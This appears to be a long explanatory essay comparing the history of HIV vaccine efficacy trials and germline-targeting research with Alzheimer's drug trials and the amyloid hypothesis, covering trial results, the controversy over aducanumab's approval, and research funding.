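HIV is hard to vaccinate against partly because it copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. Within days some of those cells go dormant, and they can start producing virus again years later. Many vaccines allow a brief infection that the body then clears, but an HIV vaccine has to prevent a lasting infection almost from the first hour. A weakened live virus, which worked for measles, is also too dangerous. In the early 1990s a weakened monkey relative of HIV protected adult macaques well, but it later caused AIDS in some vaccinated animals.

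HIV also mutates extremely fast. Its genome has about 10,000 letters, and the enzyme that copies it makes any particular one-letter change roughly once in 100,000 copies. In an untreated patient the virus infects at least ten million new cells a day. The expected number of times that a given mutation arises is therefore

$$10^{7} \times 10^{-5} = 100 \text{ per day}$$

If a single mutation lets HIV escape an antibody, viruses with that mutation will appear almost immediately. Rapid mutation has made HIV vary enormously worldwide. The genes of two viruses can differ by up to 15% within a subtype and by up to 40% between subtypes, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*.

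Antibodies also have few places to bind to HIV. The virus enters cells using spikes made of a protein called Env, and sugars cover much of each spike. Human cells carry similar sugars, so the immune system mostly ignores them, as McCurry-Schmidt explains in *New HIV vaccine shows unprecedented success in preclinical study*. The spike also changes shape when the virus infects a cell. The most conspicuous parts of the virus vary the most between strains. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) likens them to decoys, since antibodies against them work on few other strains.

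Finally, almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and people who have it can catch a second strain. Developers have no natural immunity to copy.

The explanation that researchers did not understand the mechanism only partly fits this case. By 1985 they had sequenced the whole genome of HIV, and they soon knew enough about how it copies itself to design drugs against it. But they did not know how to make the immune system produce an antibody that it hardly ever produces.

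### Ten efficacy trials

Researchers have run ten large efficacy trials of HIV vaccines, with about 44,000 participants in all.

| Trial | Phase and years | Participants | What the vaccine was meant to produce | Efficacy against infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | 3, 1998–2003 | 5,400, mostly gay and bisexual men, in North America and the Netherlands | Antibodies to Env | None |
| VAX003 | 3, 1999–2003 | 2,546 people who inject drugs, Thailand | Antibodies to Env | None |
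| STEP | 2b, 2004–2007 | 3,000 in the Americas and Australia | T cells | None; more infections in some vaccinated men |
| Phambili | 2b, 2007 | 801 in South Africa | T cells | None; more infections in vaccinated men |
| RV144 | 3, 2003–2009 | 16,402 in Thailand | Antibodies and T cells | About 31%, disputed |
| HVTN 505 | 2b, 2009–2013 | 2,504 men and transgender women, US | T cells, plus antibodies to Env | None |
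| HVTN 702 | 2b/3, 2016–2020 | 5,404 in South Africa | As RV144, adapted to local strains | None |
| Imbokodo | 2b, 2017–2021 | About 2,600 women, southern Africa | Antibodies and T cells against many strains | 14%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Mosaico | 3, 2019–2023 | About 3,900 men and transgender people, Americas and Europe | As Imbokodo | None |
| PrEPVacc | 2b, 2020–2023 | About 1,500 in eastern and southern Africa | Antibodies and T cells, from two combinations | None |

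In 1994 NIH declined to pay for efficacy trials of vaccines based on gp120, the outer part of Env, because the evidence looked too weak. VaxGen then raised private money for the two VAX trials. Its vaccines produced neutralising antibodies, but the evidence came from a small set of laboratory strains grown in cell lines, according to *Exploring HIV Vaccine Progress in the Pre-Clinical and Clinical Setting*. In monkeys, early Env vaccines had protected only against the strain they were made from.

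In people, infection rates were essentially the same with vaccine and placebo. The trials ruled out the idea that antibodies of this kind are enough. One reason, according to *A Zigzag but Upward Way to Develop an HIV-1 Vaccine*, is that loose gp120 has a very different structure from the real spike, in which three gp120 molecules are clustered together. The VAX developers had in effect used the level of antibodies that worked in a dish as a surrogate endpoint, and it did not predict protection.

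*Current approaches to HIV vaccine development* describes how the results prompted a shift to T cells. Some T cells kill infected cells, which they can recognise by fragments of the virus's internal proteins. These proteins vary less than Env. A vaccine of this type might not block infection, but researchers hoped it would at least keep the amount of virus low. They used Ad5, a disabled form of a common cold virus, to deliver the HIV genes. The approach had worked well in monkeys against one laboratory-made hybrid virus, but much less well against a tougher monkey virus.

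STEP and Phambili both stopped in September 2007, after an early analysis of STEP found that the vaccine neither prevented infection nor lowered the amount of virus in people who became infected. STEP also found more infections among vaccinated men who were uncircumcised or already had antibodies to the cold virus Ad5. *Continued Follow-Up of Phambili Phase 2b Randomized HIV-1 Vaccine Trial Participants* later also reported more infections among vaccinated men in Phambili. By then the participants knew which injection they had received, so differences in behaviour might have contributed. A possible biological explanation is that Ad5 activated the immune cells that HIV infects most readily, but nobody has established this.

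HVTN 505 tested the T-cell idea again. Its developers added Env to the vaccine, gave DNA injections before the Ad5 dose, and enrolled only circumcised volunteers without Ad5 antibodies. It also failed. In all three trials, the T-cell responses the vaccines produced did not protect people, but this does not show that T cells are useless against HIV.

### The dispute over RV144

RV144 combined two vaccines that few experts expected to work. One was the protein tested in VAX003, a trial that had just failed in the same country. The other was a canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, which had produced only weak T-cell responses. In January 2004, soon after RV144 started, 22 researchers argued in *Science* that the trial lacked a sound rationale.

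In 2009 the trial's leaders announced 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 31%. If the vaccine did nothing, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in 25. That count left out seven people who turned out to have had HIV before their first injection. With them included, efficacy was 26% and the probability of such a gap by chance rose to about one in 12. Among people who received every injection on schedule, efficacy was also 26%, but with fewer infections the probability was about one in six. The three estimates are close, so the dispute is over whether the true efficacy differs from zero.

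The result is more convincing if the vaccine was likely to work in the first place. Suppose one in ten vaccines with this little support prevents 30% of infections and the rest do nothing. A trial with 125 infections would detect a real effect of that size about half the time, and it would show a benefit for about 2.5% of useless vaccines. In 100 such trials, about five would find a real benefit and about two a false one, so roughly 30% of positive results would be wrong.

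Specialists still describe the result differently. The Phambili follow-up paper calls it a modest prevention effect, but de Miguel wrote in July 2026, in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*, that no HIV vaccine had yet shown protective efficacy in a large trial.

Researchers then compared blood samples from vaccinated people who became infected with samples from those who did not. People with more antibodies to one region of Env, called V1V2, had a lower risk of infection. This gave vaccine researchers a target, although the correlation cannot show that the antibodies protected people. For the HVTN 702 trial, developers rebuilt the vaccine for the subtype common in South Africa, replaced the ingredient that boosts the immune response and added doses.

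HVTN 702 recorded 138 infections with the vaccine and 133 with placebo. Either RV144's result was luck, or its effect was real but too weak to persist after the vaccine was modified. South African participants also faced roughly ten times the Thai volunteers' risk of infection, and more varied strains. Because the trials differed so much, HVTN 702 cannot show which explanation is correct, but it did rule out this version of the vaccine for the region that most needs one.

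The vaccines tested in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials contained "mosaic" proteins, which developers assembled by computer from many HIV strains so that the immune response would cover more of them. A similar vaccine had protected two thirds of monkeys from repeated exposure to a hybrid virus. In Imbokodo, which enrolled women in southern Africa, the estimated efficacy was 14%, and chance could easily explain it. Monkey studies had also been misleadingly encouraging before the STEP trial, so they seem to predict results in people poorly.

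### What the AMP trials added

None of the ten vaccines produced broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of HIV, so it was unclear whether such antibodies would protect people. Researchers tested this directly in the two Antibody Mediated Prevention (AMP) trials between 2016 and 2021. They gave about 4,600 people in the Americas, Europe and Africa an infusion every eight weeks of either a placebo or VRC01, a broadly neutralising antibody first isolated from a person with HIV.

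VRC01 did not significantly reduce infections overall. But it prevented about 75% of infections with strains that a low concentration of it could neutralise in the laboratory. Only about 30% of the strains circulating where the trials took place were that sensitive, so the expected overall efficacy was

$$0.30 \times 0.75 \approx 23\%$$

The two trials' actual estimates were 27% and 9%, neither clearly different from zero.

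AMP ruled out VRC01 as a standalone product, but it was probably the most informative of these trials. It showed that an antibody can prevent HIV infection in people, and that a laboratory test can predict which strains the antibody will stop. Vaccine developers could now aim for a measurable level of antibody in the blood, with better evidence for that target than the VAX developers had.

### Germline targeting

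A minority of people with HIV develop broadly neutralising antibodies, typically after years of infection. Each B cell, the type of immune cell that makes antibodies, carries its own version of the antibody genes. When a B cell binds to a piece of virus, it multiplies, its antibody genes mutate, and the descendants that bind best tend to survive. Tumours evolve through a similar process of mutation and selection. Broadly neutralising antibodies need unusually many of these mutations. The B cells whose descendants could make them are rare, and in their original, or "germline", form they barely bind to the real virus, so an ordinary vaccine doesn't activate them.

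Germline targeting is an attempt to guide these cells with a planned series of different vaccines.

1. A priming dose contains an engineered protein that the rare B cells can bind to, which makes them multiply.
2. Later doses look more and more like the real Env spike. At each step, B cells survive if their new mutations help them bind to the more realistic version.
3. Final doses contain real spikes from several strains, which favours antibodies that recognise what the strains have in common.

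The first human test of the priming step was IAVI G001, named after the nonprofit International AIDS Vaccine Initiative. *Nanotechnology-Enabled Vaccines for Malaria, Tuberculosis, HIV, and Dengue* reports that 36 of the 48 participants received the vaccine, and that 97% of those 36 made the B cells the developers wanted. These cells were early relatives of the ones that make VRC01, but their antibodies could not yet neutralise a broad range of HIV strains. The trial did not test whether the vaccine protected people from HIV.

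Willis, Prabhakaran and colleagues reported the next two trials in *Vaccination with mRNA-encoded nanoparticles drives early maturation of HIV bnAb precursors* (2025). In G002, 60 American adults received different combinations of the priming vaccine and a first booster, both delivered as mRNA. The researchers considered this a crucial test, because if one well-designed booster could not help the cells mature further, a series of boosters would probably fail too. In G003, 18 adults in Rwanda and South Africa received the priming vaccine alone.

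Priming worked in 49 of 52 people in G002 and 17 of 18 in G003. The four people who did not respond all lacked the gene variants from which these antibodies develop, so some people may need a different primer. After the booster, the antibodies gained mutations and bound more strongly, as hoped. But 18% of G002's participants had skin reactions, including 10% who had hives or similar welts that lasted six weeks or more. That 10% is over 140 times the rate in trials of Moderna's other mRNA vaccines, and the cause is unknown.

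In October 2026, Caniels, Prabhakaran and colleagues reported in *Sequential vaccination matures VRC01-class HIV-1 neutralizing antibodies in humans* that they had given a realistic Env spike as a booster to 12 people who had received a different priming vaccine more than a year earlier on average. The primed cells were still there, and the booster reactivated some of them. Three antibodies that the team isolated neutralised between 18% and 31% of 119 strains from around the world. This is real breadth, but the antibodies came from individual cells that the team selected, so the result does not mean that a participant's blood could block that share of strains. A separate trial at Duke also produced low levels of broadly neutralising antibodies before researchers stopped it because one of its 15 participants had a severe allergic reaction.

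### The 2026 macaque studies

Researchers have gone furthest in monkeys, where they can give a full series of doses. In a mid-2026 *Nature* study, Jon Steichen and colleagues gave macaques the whole series over about two years. McCurry-Schmidt, writing for one of the institutes involved, says that about 44% of the animals made broadly neutralising antibodies in their blood. The team did not test whether the animals resisted infection, but IAVI's *Vaccination induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy* (2026) reports that serum from the animal with the best response had activity at a level that earlier animal experiments suggest would protect.

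Bull and Burnett, who were not part of the study, describe the same 44% more cautiously, as the share of animals that neutralised the strain the vaccine was based on. They say just over a quarter reached a breadth of 50%, meaning that their serum neutralised half of a varied panel of strains. The two descriptions differ greatly, because many earlier vaccines also produced antibodies against their own strain. The result is new even on Bull and Burnett's reading.

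In two other Nature papers from 2026, researchers targeted a different part of the spike. One team reported broadly protective antibodies in every macaque it tested, according to The Microbiologist, and the other reached broad neutralisation in 36 weeks. Breadth ranged from 20% to 70% between animals across the two studies.

A vaccine that produced several unrelated types of antibody might block more strains. If three types each blocked half of all strains, and strains that escaped one were no more likely to escape the others, together they would block seven strains in eight. Nobody has yet combined several such vaccination series in one vaccine, and each series currently needs more than five boosters, which would be impractical in most places where HIV is common.

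Experts disagree about how far the results will carry over to humans. Shane Crotty, who co-led the Steichen study and compares the project to Apollo, believes the vaccine is even more likely to work in people than in macaques because of differences in antibody genes. Bull and Burnett think it is too early to assume this. They are most doubtful about the other two studies, because humans have no direct equivalent of one macaque gene segment that many of those antibodies use. Two of the priming vaccines are already in human trials.

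### Spending and the US cuts

NIH spent nearly $600 million on HIV vaccine research in 2022, or 81% of the world total, according to *HIV vaccine research funding faces an uncertain future* (Abboud, 2025). The world total was therefore about $730 million. Global spending rose from a little over $300 million in 2000 to a peak of about $960 million in 2007, then stayed above $800 million for most of the following decade. The total since 2000 is probably around $17 billion, which is a lot for one product but far less than the War on Cancer received. It equals about three years of the National Cancer Institute's budget at its 2019 level.

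Much of the work on broadly neutralising antibodies came from two NIH-funded consortia, led by Duke and Scripps Research, which each received $129 million over seven years from 2019. On 30 May 2025, NIH told them it would not renew the funding. Officials said the government had chosen "to go with currently available approaches to eliminate HIV", according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Is Ending Multiple HIV Vaccine Studies, Scientists and Officials Say*. AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy group, put the consortia's funding at about $67 million a year, a tenth of the world total. The two awards average only about $37 million a year, so AVAC may have counted other money.

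NIH announced a replacement programme in September 2025 and dropped it in March 2026. Duke's consortium had eight vaccine trials running or planned, but only enough money to make the vaccine for one of them. In October 2026 NIH published a research plan to 2030 that shifts priority from basic and clinical science to getting existing tools to more people (Collins, *New US HIV research plan*, 2026). The same month, NIH told its HIV trial networks to hold off on new studies that would run past November 2027 (Hull, *Global Health Watch*, 2026). On 20 November, Hull reported that NIH had finally invited applications for the networks' next round of funding (*Ensuring the future of clinical trials networks*, 2026).

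The government justified the 2025 cut by saying that existing prevention was good enough, not that the vaccine research was failing. Many researchers thought their prospects had never been better. Because the cut had little to do with scientific promise, it comes close to a test of how research funding affects progress. One field with no comparison group won't provide a precise estimate, but a long delay in developing a vaccine would be some evidence that the money mattered. Stuart Shapiro, an NIH programme officer, expects vaccine development to continue more slowly.

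### What a run of failed trials can show

None of the ten trials led to a licensed vaccine, but this is only modest evidence that HIV is harder than an ordinary target, because the trials tested just four or five basic ideas, some of them two or three times. The normal success rate in phase 2, the stage at which most drugs first have to show signs of benefit, is roughly 30%. At that rate, four or five unrelated ideas would all fail between 17% and 24% of the time, while ten would all fail only about 3% of the time. The biology is a much better reason to think that HIV is harder.

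The trials are even weaker evidence of how near a solution is. The same list of failures could have occurred whether a vaccine was one good idea away or fifty years away. No efficacy trial has tested a vaccine that produces broadly neutralising antibodies, so none of the ten results counts directly against germline targeting.

The failed HIV vaccine trials count against trusting early signs of success. Before most of these trials, developers had encouraging immune responses or results in monkeys, and the current optimism depends on the same two kinds of evidence. Mark Feinberg, who heads IAVI, said in 2025 that a vaccine was "closer than ever before", but people could have said the same before several of the trials that failed. The best reason to expect better this time is the AMP trials, which showed in people that broadly neutralizing antibodies can prevent infection.

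Even if germline targeting works, it will take a long time. Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away, and proposes that it be a proof of concept, followed by a separate licensing trial. Recruiting may be harder too, since researchers can't ethically withhold the highly effective prevention drugs that now exist, such as the twice-yearly injection lenacapavir. If the first trial began in 2031 and each took four years, as Imbokodo did, regulators would see the results in about 2039, 55 years after Heckler's announcement.

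## Alzheimer's drug trials and the amyloid hypothesis

HIV vaccine developers had no natural immunity to copy and tested four or five different ideas. Researchers studying Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, had a theory with strong genetic support, the amyloid hypothesis. Around half of the drugs they hoped would slow the disease were based on it.

### Amyloid, tau and the genetic evidence

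The brains of people who die with Alzheimer's contain two kinds of deposit. Plaques lie between the nerve cells and consist mostly of amyloid-beta, a fragment of a longer protein called APP. Tangles form inside the nerve cells and consist of tau, a protein that normally stabilises the cell's internal transport system. Amyloid-beta forms when one enzyme (beta-secretase) cuts APP and a second (gamma-secretase) cuts what remains. The fragments vary slightly in length, and the longer ones stick together more easily.

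In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis in *Science*. They proposed that a build-up of amyloid-beta starts Alzheimer's disease, and that tangles, dying cells and dementia follow from it. If so, drugs might work by blocking either of the two enzymes that produce amyloid-beta or by clearing it from the brain.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from genetics.

- **Early-onset families.** In some families, people develop Alzheimer's in their forties or fifties. The mutations responsible are in three genes, one for APP itself and two for presenilins, which form the cutting part of gamma-secretase. All three genes therefore affect how the brain makes amyloid-beta.
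- **Down syndrome.** The APP gene is on chromosome 21, and people with Down syndrome have three copies of that chromosome. Nearly all have plaques by the age of 40, and most who live long enough develop dementia. A few people have an extra copy of only part of the chromosome, without the APP gene, and the known cases reached their seventies without Alzheimer's.
- **The Icelandic mutation.** In 2012 researchers in Iceland described a rare change in APP that makes it harder for beta-secretase to cut. In cell cultures it lowered amyloid-beta production by about 40%. It was roughly five times as common among healthy old people as among Alzheimer's patients.

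Mutations in the tau gene, by contrast, cause a different dementia in which tangles form without plaques. This suggests that amyloid comes before tau in Alzheimer's.

There is good evidence that too much amyloid-beta can cause Alzheimer's. It is less certain that the same process explains most cases, because early-onset Alzheimer's makes up only 1–5% of the total, according to *Alzheimer’s Disease, and Breast and Prostate Cancer Research*. The largest known genetic risk for the common late-onset form is a variant called APOE4. People with two copies are nearly 15 times as likely to develop the disease, but APOE4 affects cholesterol and inflammation as well as amyloid.

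The genetic evidence also provides little information about treatment. People with the Icelandic mutation make less amyloid-beta all their lives, whereas a patient with symptoms has usually had plaques for 15 years or more. As with the invented drug Palvenol, removing the protein that started the damage may not help if the damage now continues without it.

### The 99.6% failure rate

People who cite Alzheimer's as a warning often say that 99.6% of Alzheimer's drugs fail. The figure comes from *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014), which reviewed 413 trials of 244 compounds in the US trial registry from 2002 to 2012. Only one of the compounds was approved: memantine, which eases symptoms without slowing the disease.

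The 0.4% success rate is real but easy to misread. Cummings and his co-authors left out 14 compounds that were still in phase 3, but they counted every compound still in phase 1 or 2 as a failure, even though a drug that entered phase 1 in 2011 could not have been approved by 2012. The registry was also incomplete before 2007, and lists only five Alzheimer's trials for 2002. The count covers every kind of drug, and more than a third of the trials tested treatments for symptoms. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* nevertheless presents 0.4% as the success rate for drugs meant to change the course of the disease, although none of those drugs succeeded.

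The phase 3 figures are more informative, because they exclude trials still in progress. Of 54 compounds, only memantine was approved. Even at the FDA guide's cautious phase 3 success rate of 25–30%, about 14 to 16 would have succeeded. In large studies of drug development, the usual rate is roughly 50–60%, or about 27 to 32 successes out of 54. Many of the drugs were based on the same theory, so their failures were not independent, but the record is still far worse than normal.

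Of the 146 compounds intended to change the course of the disease, 70 targeted amyloid, 13 targeted tau and 62 were meant to protect nerve cells in other ways. None of the other approaches had succeeded either. Cummings and colleagues also thought the field was small for such a common disease, with 108 trials under way compared with 1,438 for cancer.

A later count in *The highest clinical trial failure rate* lists two successful drugs and 98 failures since 2003, a success rate of 2%. One of the two is aducanumab, which its maker has since abandoned. The other, oligomannate, won approval only in China.

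### Five failures

The table lists five of the best-known failures.

| Drug | How it was meant to work | Trials | Effect on plaque | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN1792 | A vaccine that prompts the body to make antibodies to amyloid-beta | Phase 2, 372 people, dosing stopped in 2002 | Cleared much of it in some patients | About 6% of those vaccinated had brain inflammation; no clear benefit |
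| Semagacestat | Blocks gamma-secretase | Two phase 3 trials, about 2,600 people, stopped in 2010 | Cut production of amyloid-beta; not designed to clear plaque | Daily functioning got worse at the higher dose; more skin cancers and infections |
| Bapineuzumab | An antibody to amyloid-beta | Two phase 3 trials, about 2,450 people, ended in 2012 | Slowed the build-up slightly, in APOE4 carriers | No benefit; some brain swelling |
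| Solanezumab | An antibody to free-floating amyloid-beta | Three phase 3 trials, about 4,200 people, ended between 2012 and 2016 | Little or none | Slightly slower decline, which chance could explain in the last and largest trial |
| Verubecestat | Blocks beta-secretase | Two phase 3 trials, about 3,400 people, stopped in 2017 and 2018 | Reduced it slightly | No benefit in people with dementia; somewhat worse scores in people at an earlier stage |

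AN1792 produced the most troubling result for the hypothesis. Researchers examined the brains of eight people who had received the vaccine in an earlier, smaller trial and later died. Two had almost no plaque left, yet both had severe dementia before they died, as did five of the other six. Clearing plaque did not prevent severe dementia in these patients, although they were few and already had dementia when they were vaccinated.

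The other four drugs removed little plaque. Trials of semagacestat and verubecestat tested whether making less amyloid-beta would help people who were already ill, and it did not. But the enzymes these drugs block, gamma-secretase and beta-secretase, also cut other proteins that the brain needs, so side effects could have hidden a small benefit. Trials of solanezumab and bapineuzumab barely tested plaque removal, partly because brain swelling had led bapineuzumab's developers to keep the dose low. So by 2018, the field had spent more than fifteen years on large trials without finding out whether thoroughly removing plaque would slow the disease.

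### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen's antibody aducanumab removed plaque. The company enrolled about 3,300 participants in two phase 3 trials of identical design, then stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. Seven months later, it announced that one trial had turned positive with more data. High-dose patients in that trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but high-dose patients in the other trial did no better than the placebo group.

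In November 2020, the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency had accepted plaque reduction as a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, even though several earlier drugs had changed amyloid without helping patients.

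Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, agreed to pay for it only for patients in trials. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug, and the confirmatory trial that would have settled whether it works was never finished.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

Better evidence came from lecanemab, an antibody developed by the Japanese company Eisai with Biogen. Its phase 3 trial, CLARITY AD, enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's and amyloid in the brain. After 18 months lecanemab had removed most of the plaque.

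The investigators measured decline with the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse. Scores rose by 1.66 points on placebo and 1.21 on lecanemab, so the drug slowed decline by

$$\frac{1.66 - 1.21}{1.66} = \frac{0.45}{1.66} \approx 27\%$$

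Chance would very rarely produce a gap of this size in so large a trial. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023.

Eli Lilly's antibody donanemab had a similar effect. In its phase 3 trial of 1,736 people, it slowed decline by 29%, or 0.7 points, over about 18 months. Patients could switch to placebo once scans showed that their plaque had cleared. Eli Lilly (2023) reported that the gap with placebo kept widening even though many participants had stopped treatment after 6 or 12 months. The company also reported 60% slower decline among participants at the earliest stage, but this was one of several subgroups. The FDA approved donanemab in July 2024.

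These two trials are strong evidence that plaque is not harmless debris, since removing harmless debris would not slow the disease. But removing plaque achieves little at this stage, as patients still declined at roughly 70% of the usual rate with most of it gone.

Both drugs can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Scans showed swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab, against about 2% on placebo. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but investigators linked three deaths in the donanemab trial to the treatment. The risk is highest in people with two copies of APOE4, who are also the most likely to get Alzheimer's. The European Union therefore excludes them from treatment with donanemab (*Efficacy and safety of donanemab in the European eligible population*, 2026).

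### Do patients notice the benefit?

A patient's score can change only in steps of at least half a point, so the average benefit of lecanemab is smaller than the smallest change a doctor could record. In one widely cited study, clinicians began to judge a decline meaningful at about one point for people with mild impairment and 1.6 points for people with mild dementia. The average benefit of each drug is well below both thresholds.

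But this standard is nearly impossible to meet in an 18-month trial. Patients on placebo in CLARITY AD lost only 1.66 points, so a drug would have had to prevent 60% of the decline to gain one point, and a drug that stopped the disease completely would barely have passed the higher threshold. It may be more useful to think of the benefit as time. If decline is steady, patients on placebo had lost 1.21 points after

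$$18 \times \frac{1.21}{1.66} \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

so patients on lecanemab were about five months behind them. Whether five months is worth regular infusions, repeated brain scans and some risk of a bleed is partly a question of values, and patients may reasonably disagree.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, took the more pessimistic view in April 2026. In *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, its reviewers combined 17 trials of antibodies to amyloid, with 20,342 participants in total. They called the effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial" and the effect on daily functioning small at best. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, but the reviewers found no increase in deaths. They concluded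 that future research should focus on other mechanisms.

Critics replied that only two of the 17 trials tested the approved drugs. In Hoffman's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*, psychiatrist Steve Macfarlane called it unfair to average two successes with 15 failures. Neurologist Chris Rowe said that less than about 0.1% of an injected antibody reaches the brain, and that early developers often used doses that were far too low.

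The critics are right about the approved drugs, because a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab learns little from the failure of solanezumab. The pooled result is also a poor test of the amyloid hypothesis, since it mixes drugs that cleared plaque with drugs that did not. But even Macfarlane describes the effect as small, so the two sides disagree less about its size than about whether it is worthwhile. In Britain, the body that decides which drugs the health service should fund is reconsidering both approved drugs after their makers won appeals, according to Medical Brief.

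### Does the benefit grow?

The case for the antibodies would be much stronger if longer treatment turned the five months into a year or two. At a conference in November 2026, Eisai and Biogen presented five-year data from people who had continued on lecanemab after CLARITY AD. Pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that these people were 36% less likely to progress to the next stage of the disease than people in "natural history" cohorts. These cohorts are groups of untreated patients whom researchers followed for other purposes.

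This comparison isn't randomised. People who stay on a demanding treatment for five years are probably healthier and better supported than average, and those who did badly may have dropped out. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) noted that the companies had not yet published the data in a journal. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) also reported growing benefits over three years in an extension of the donanemab trial. Growing benefits are plausible, but neither extension can establish them.

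### Drugs that do not target amyloid

Semaglutide, sold for diabetes and obesity as Ozempic and Wegovy, was the most prominent alternative. Health records had suggested that people who took such drugs developed dementia less often. Its maker, Novo Nordisk, gave it or a placebo to 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's in two phase 3 trials. In November 2025 the company reported that semaglutide did not slow the disease, although some biological markers improved. The people in the health records who took such drugs probably differed from those who didn't in ways the researchers had not adjusted for, or the drug may lower the risk of dementia without helping those who already have it.

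AriBio's daily pill AR1001 relaxes blood vessels and increases blood flow to the brain. Its year-long phase 3 trial enrolled 1,535 people. pharmaphorum reports that the result for all participants missed statistical significance, but that decline was 31% slower among people who took no other Alzheimer's drug. When a trial fails overall, a good result in one group is weak evidence, because investigators can usually find some group that did well by chance.

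The most closely watched candidate is diranersen, a short strand of synthetic genetic material that doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord. It binds to the molecules that carry the instructions for making the protein tau, so cells make less of it. Biogen tested three dosing schedules in the phase 2 CELIA trial, which had 416 participants. The table shows the 76-week results that Biogen (2026) reported.

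| Dose | Participants | Points saved compared with placebo | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg every six months | 60 | 0.54 | 26% |
| 115 mg every six months | 115 | 0.28 | 14% |
| 115 mg every three months | 116 | 0.18 | 9% |

Diranersen lowered tau in the spinal fluid by 50–65%, and scans showed less tau in the brain. Biogen had designed the trial, CELIA, to show that higher doses worked better. They did not, so the trial missed its primary endpoint, the main outcome that investigators choose in advance.

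The benefit was largest in the group given the lowest dose, which was also the smallest group and so the most susceptible to chance. The benefit was clearer on several other cognitive tests, at as much as 50%, but a measure of daily functioning showed no difference from placebo. Outside analysts quoted by Clinical Trials Arena (2026) thought the trial supported tau as a target, but judged the benefit similar to or smaller than that of the amyloid antibodies.

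In November 2026 Biogen reported that the benefit at 60 mg had grown to 38%, or 1.09 points, after 96 weeks. By then the placebo-controlled part of the trial had ended, and people who began on placebo had received one dose of diranersen or none, a neurologist explains in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026). Half of the 1.09-point gap opened in the last 20 weeks, when participants knew they were getting the drug. The published percentages imply that the comparison group began to decline faster during those weeks, from about 0.12 points a month to 0.17. This could be the natural course of the disease or noise. Biogen plans to start a phase 3 trial in 2027.

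### Treating people before they have symptoms

If amyloid starts the disease and other processes then sustain it, the best time to remove amyloid is before symptoms appear. Trials of this idea are slow and expensive because most participants will stay well for years whether or not the drug works.

The results so far are disappointing. In the A4 trial, 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had amyloid in the brain but no symptoms took solanezumab or a placebo for about four and a half years. The investigators reported in 2023 that the drug did not slow their decline. Plaque continued to build up in both groups, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of removing it.

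Another trial tested solanezumab and gantenerumab, an antibody that does clear plaque, in people from families with early-onset mutations. Neither drug slowed cognitive decline in the main results, announced in 2020. Some participants then continued on gantenerumab at higher doses. The 22 who had no symptoms at the start and had taken it longest were treated for eight years on average. In 2025 the investigators reported that this group's risk of developing symptoms was about half what they would have expected. This is the most encouraging prevention result so far, but with so few people and no placebo group over the full period, it could easily be due to chance.

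The decisive trial is probably Lilly's test of donanemab in people who have signs of the disease but no symptoms. Its registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists an enrolment of 2,996 and November 2027 as the expected completion date for the main results. If donanemab clears plaque years before symptoms and people still decline at the usual rate, it will be hard to defend amyloid as a useful target for treatment. If the drug prevents a large share of cases, that would suggest the main problem with earlier trials was treating people too late in the disease.

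### Spending and the 2025 goal

In January 2011 President Barack Obama signed the National Alzheimer's Project Act, which required the government to write a national plan. The first plan, published in 2012, set a goal to "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". The National Cancer Act had no official target date. At the end of 2025 doctors had two drugs that slowed early Alzheimer's by less than a third, and none proven to prevent it. Congress had already extended the act to 2035.

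Companies have provided most of the money for Alzheimer's drug trials. Cummings and co-authors estimated in 2022 that private firms had spent $42.5 billion on these trials since 1995, more than half of it on phase 3. The total, which excludes laboratory work, is about two and a half times what the world has spent on HIV vaccine research since 2000.

NIH spent about $450 million on Alzheimer's research in 2011 and roughly $3.8 billion in 2024, although the later figure includes related dementias. Most of the increase came after 2015. By then, lecanemab and donanemab had both entered human trials, and nearly all the failed trials in the table had begun even earlier. The record therefore shows the results of heavy company spending on trials while public research funding was fairly modest. It is weak evidence about the effects of the larger federal budget, because a drug based on a discovery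 made in 2018 would normally still be in trials.

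## Why the Alzheimer's drugs failed: three explanations compared

Researchers mostly agree on what happened in the Alzheimer's trials but disagree on why the drugs failed, and each explanation has different implications for funding. If amyloid was the wrong target, more money would have led to more failures of the same kind. If the drugs were too weak and patients took them too late, more money could have paid for better drugs and for trials that treated patients earlier. If a few influential people kept rival ideas out, the effect of more money would have depended on who distributed it.

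### The case that amyloid was the wrong target

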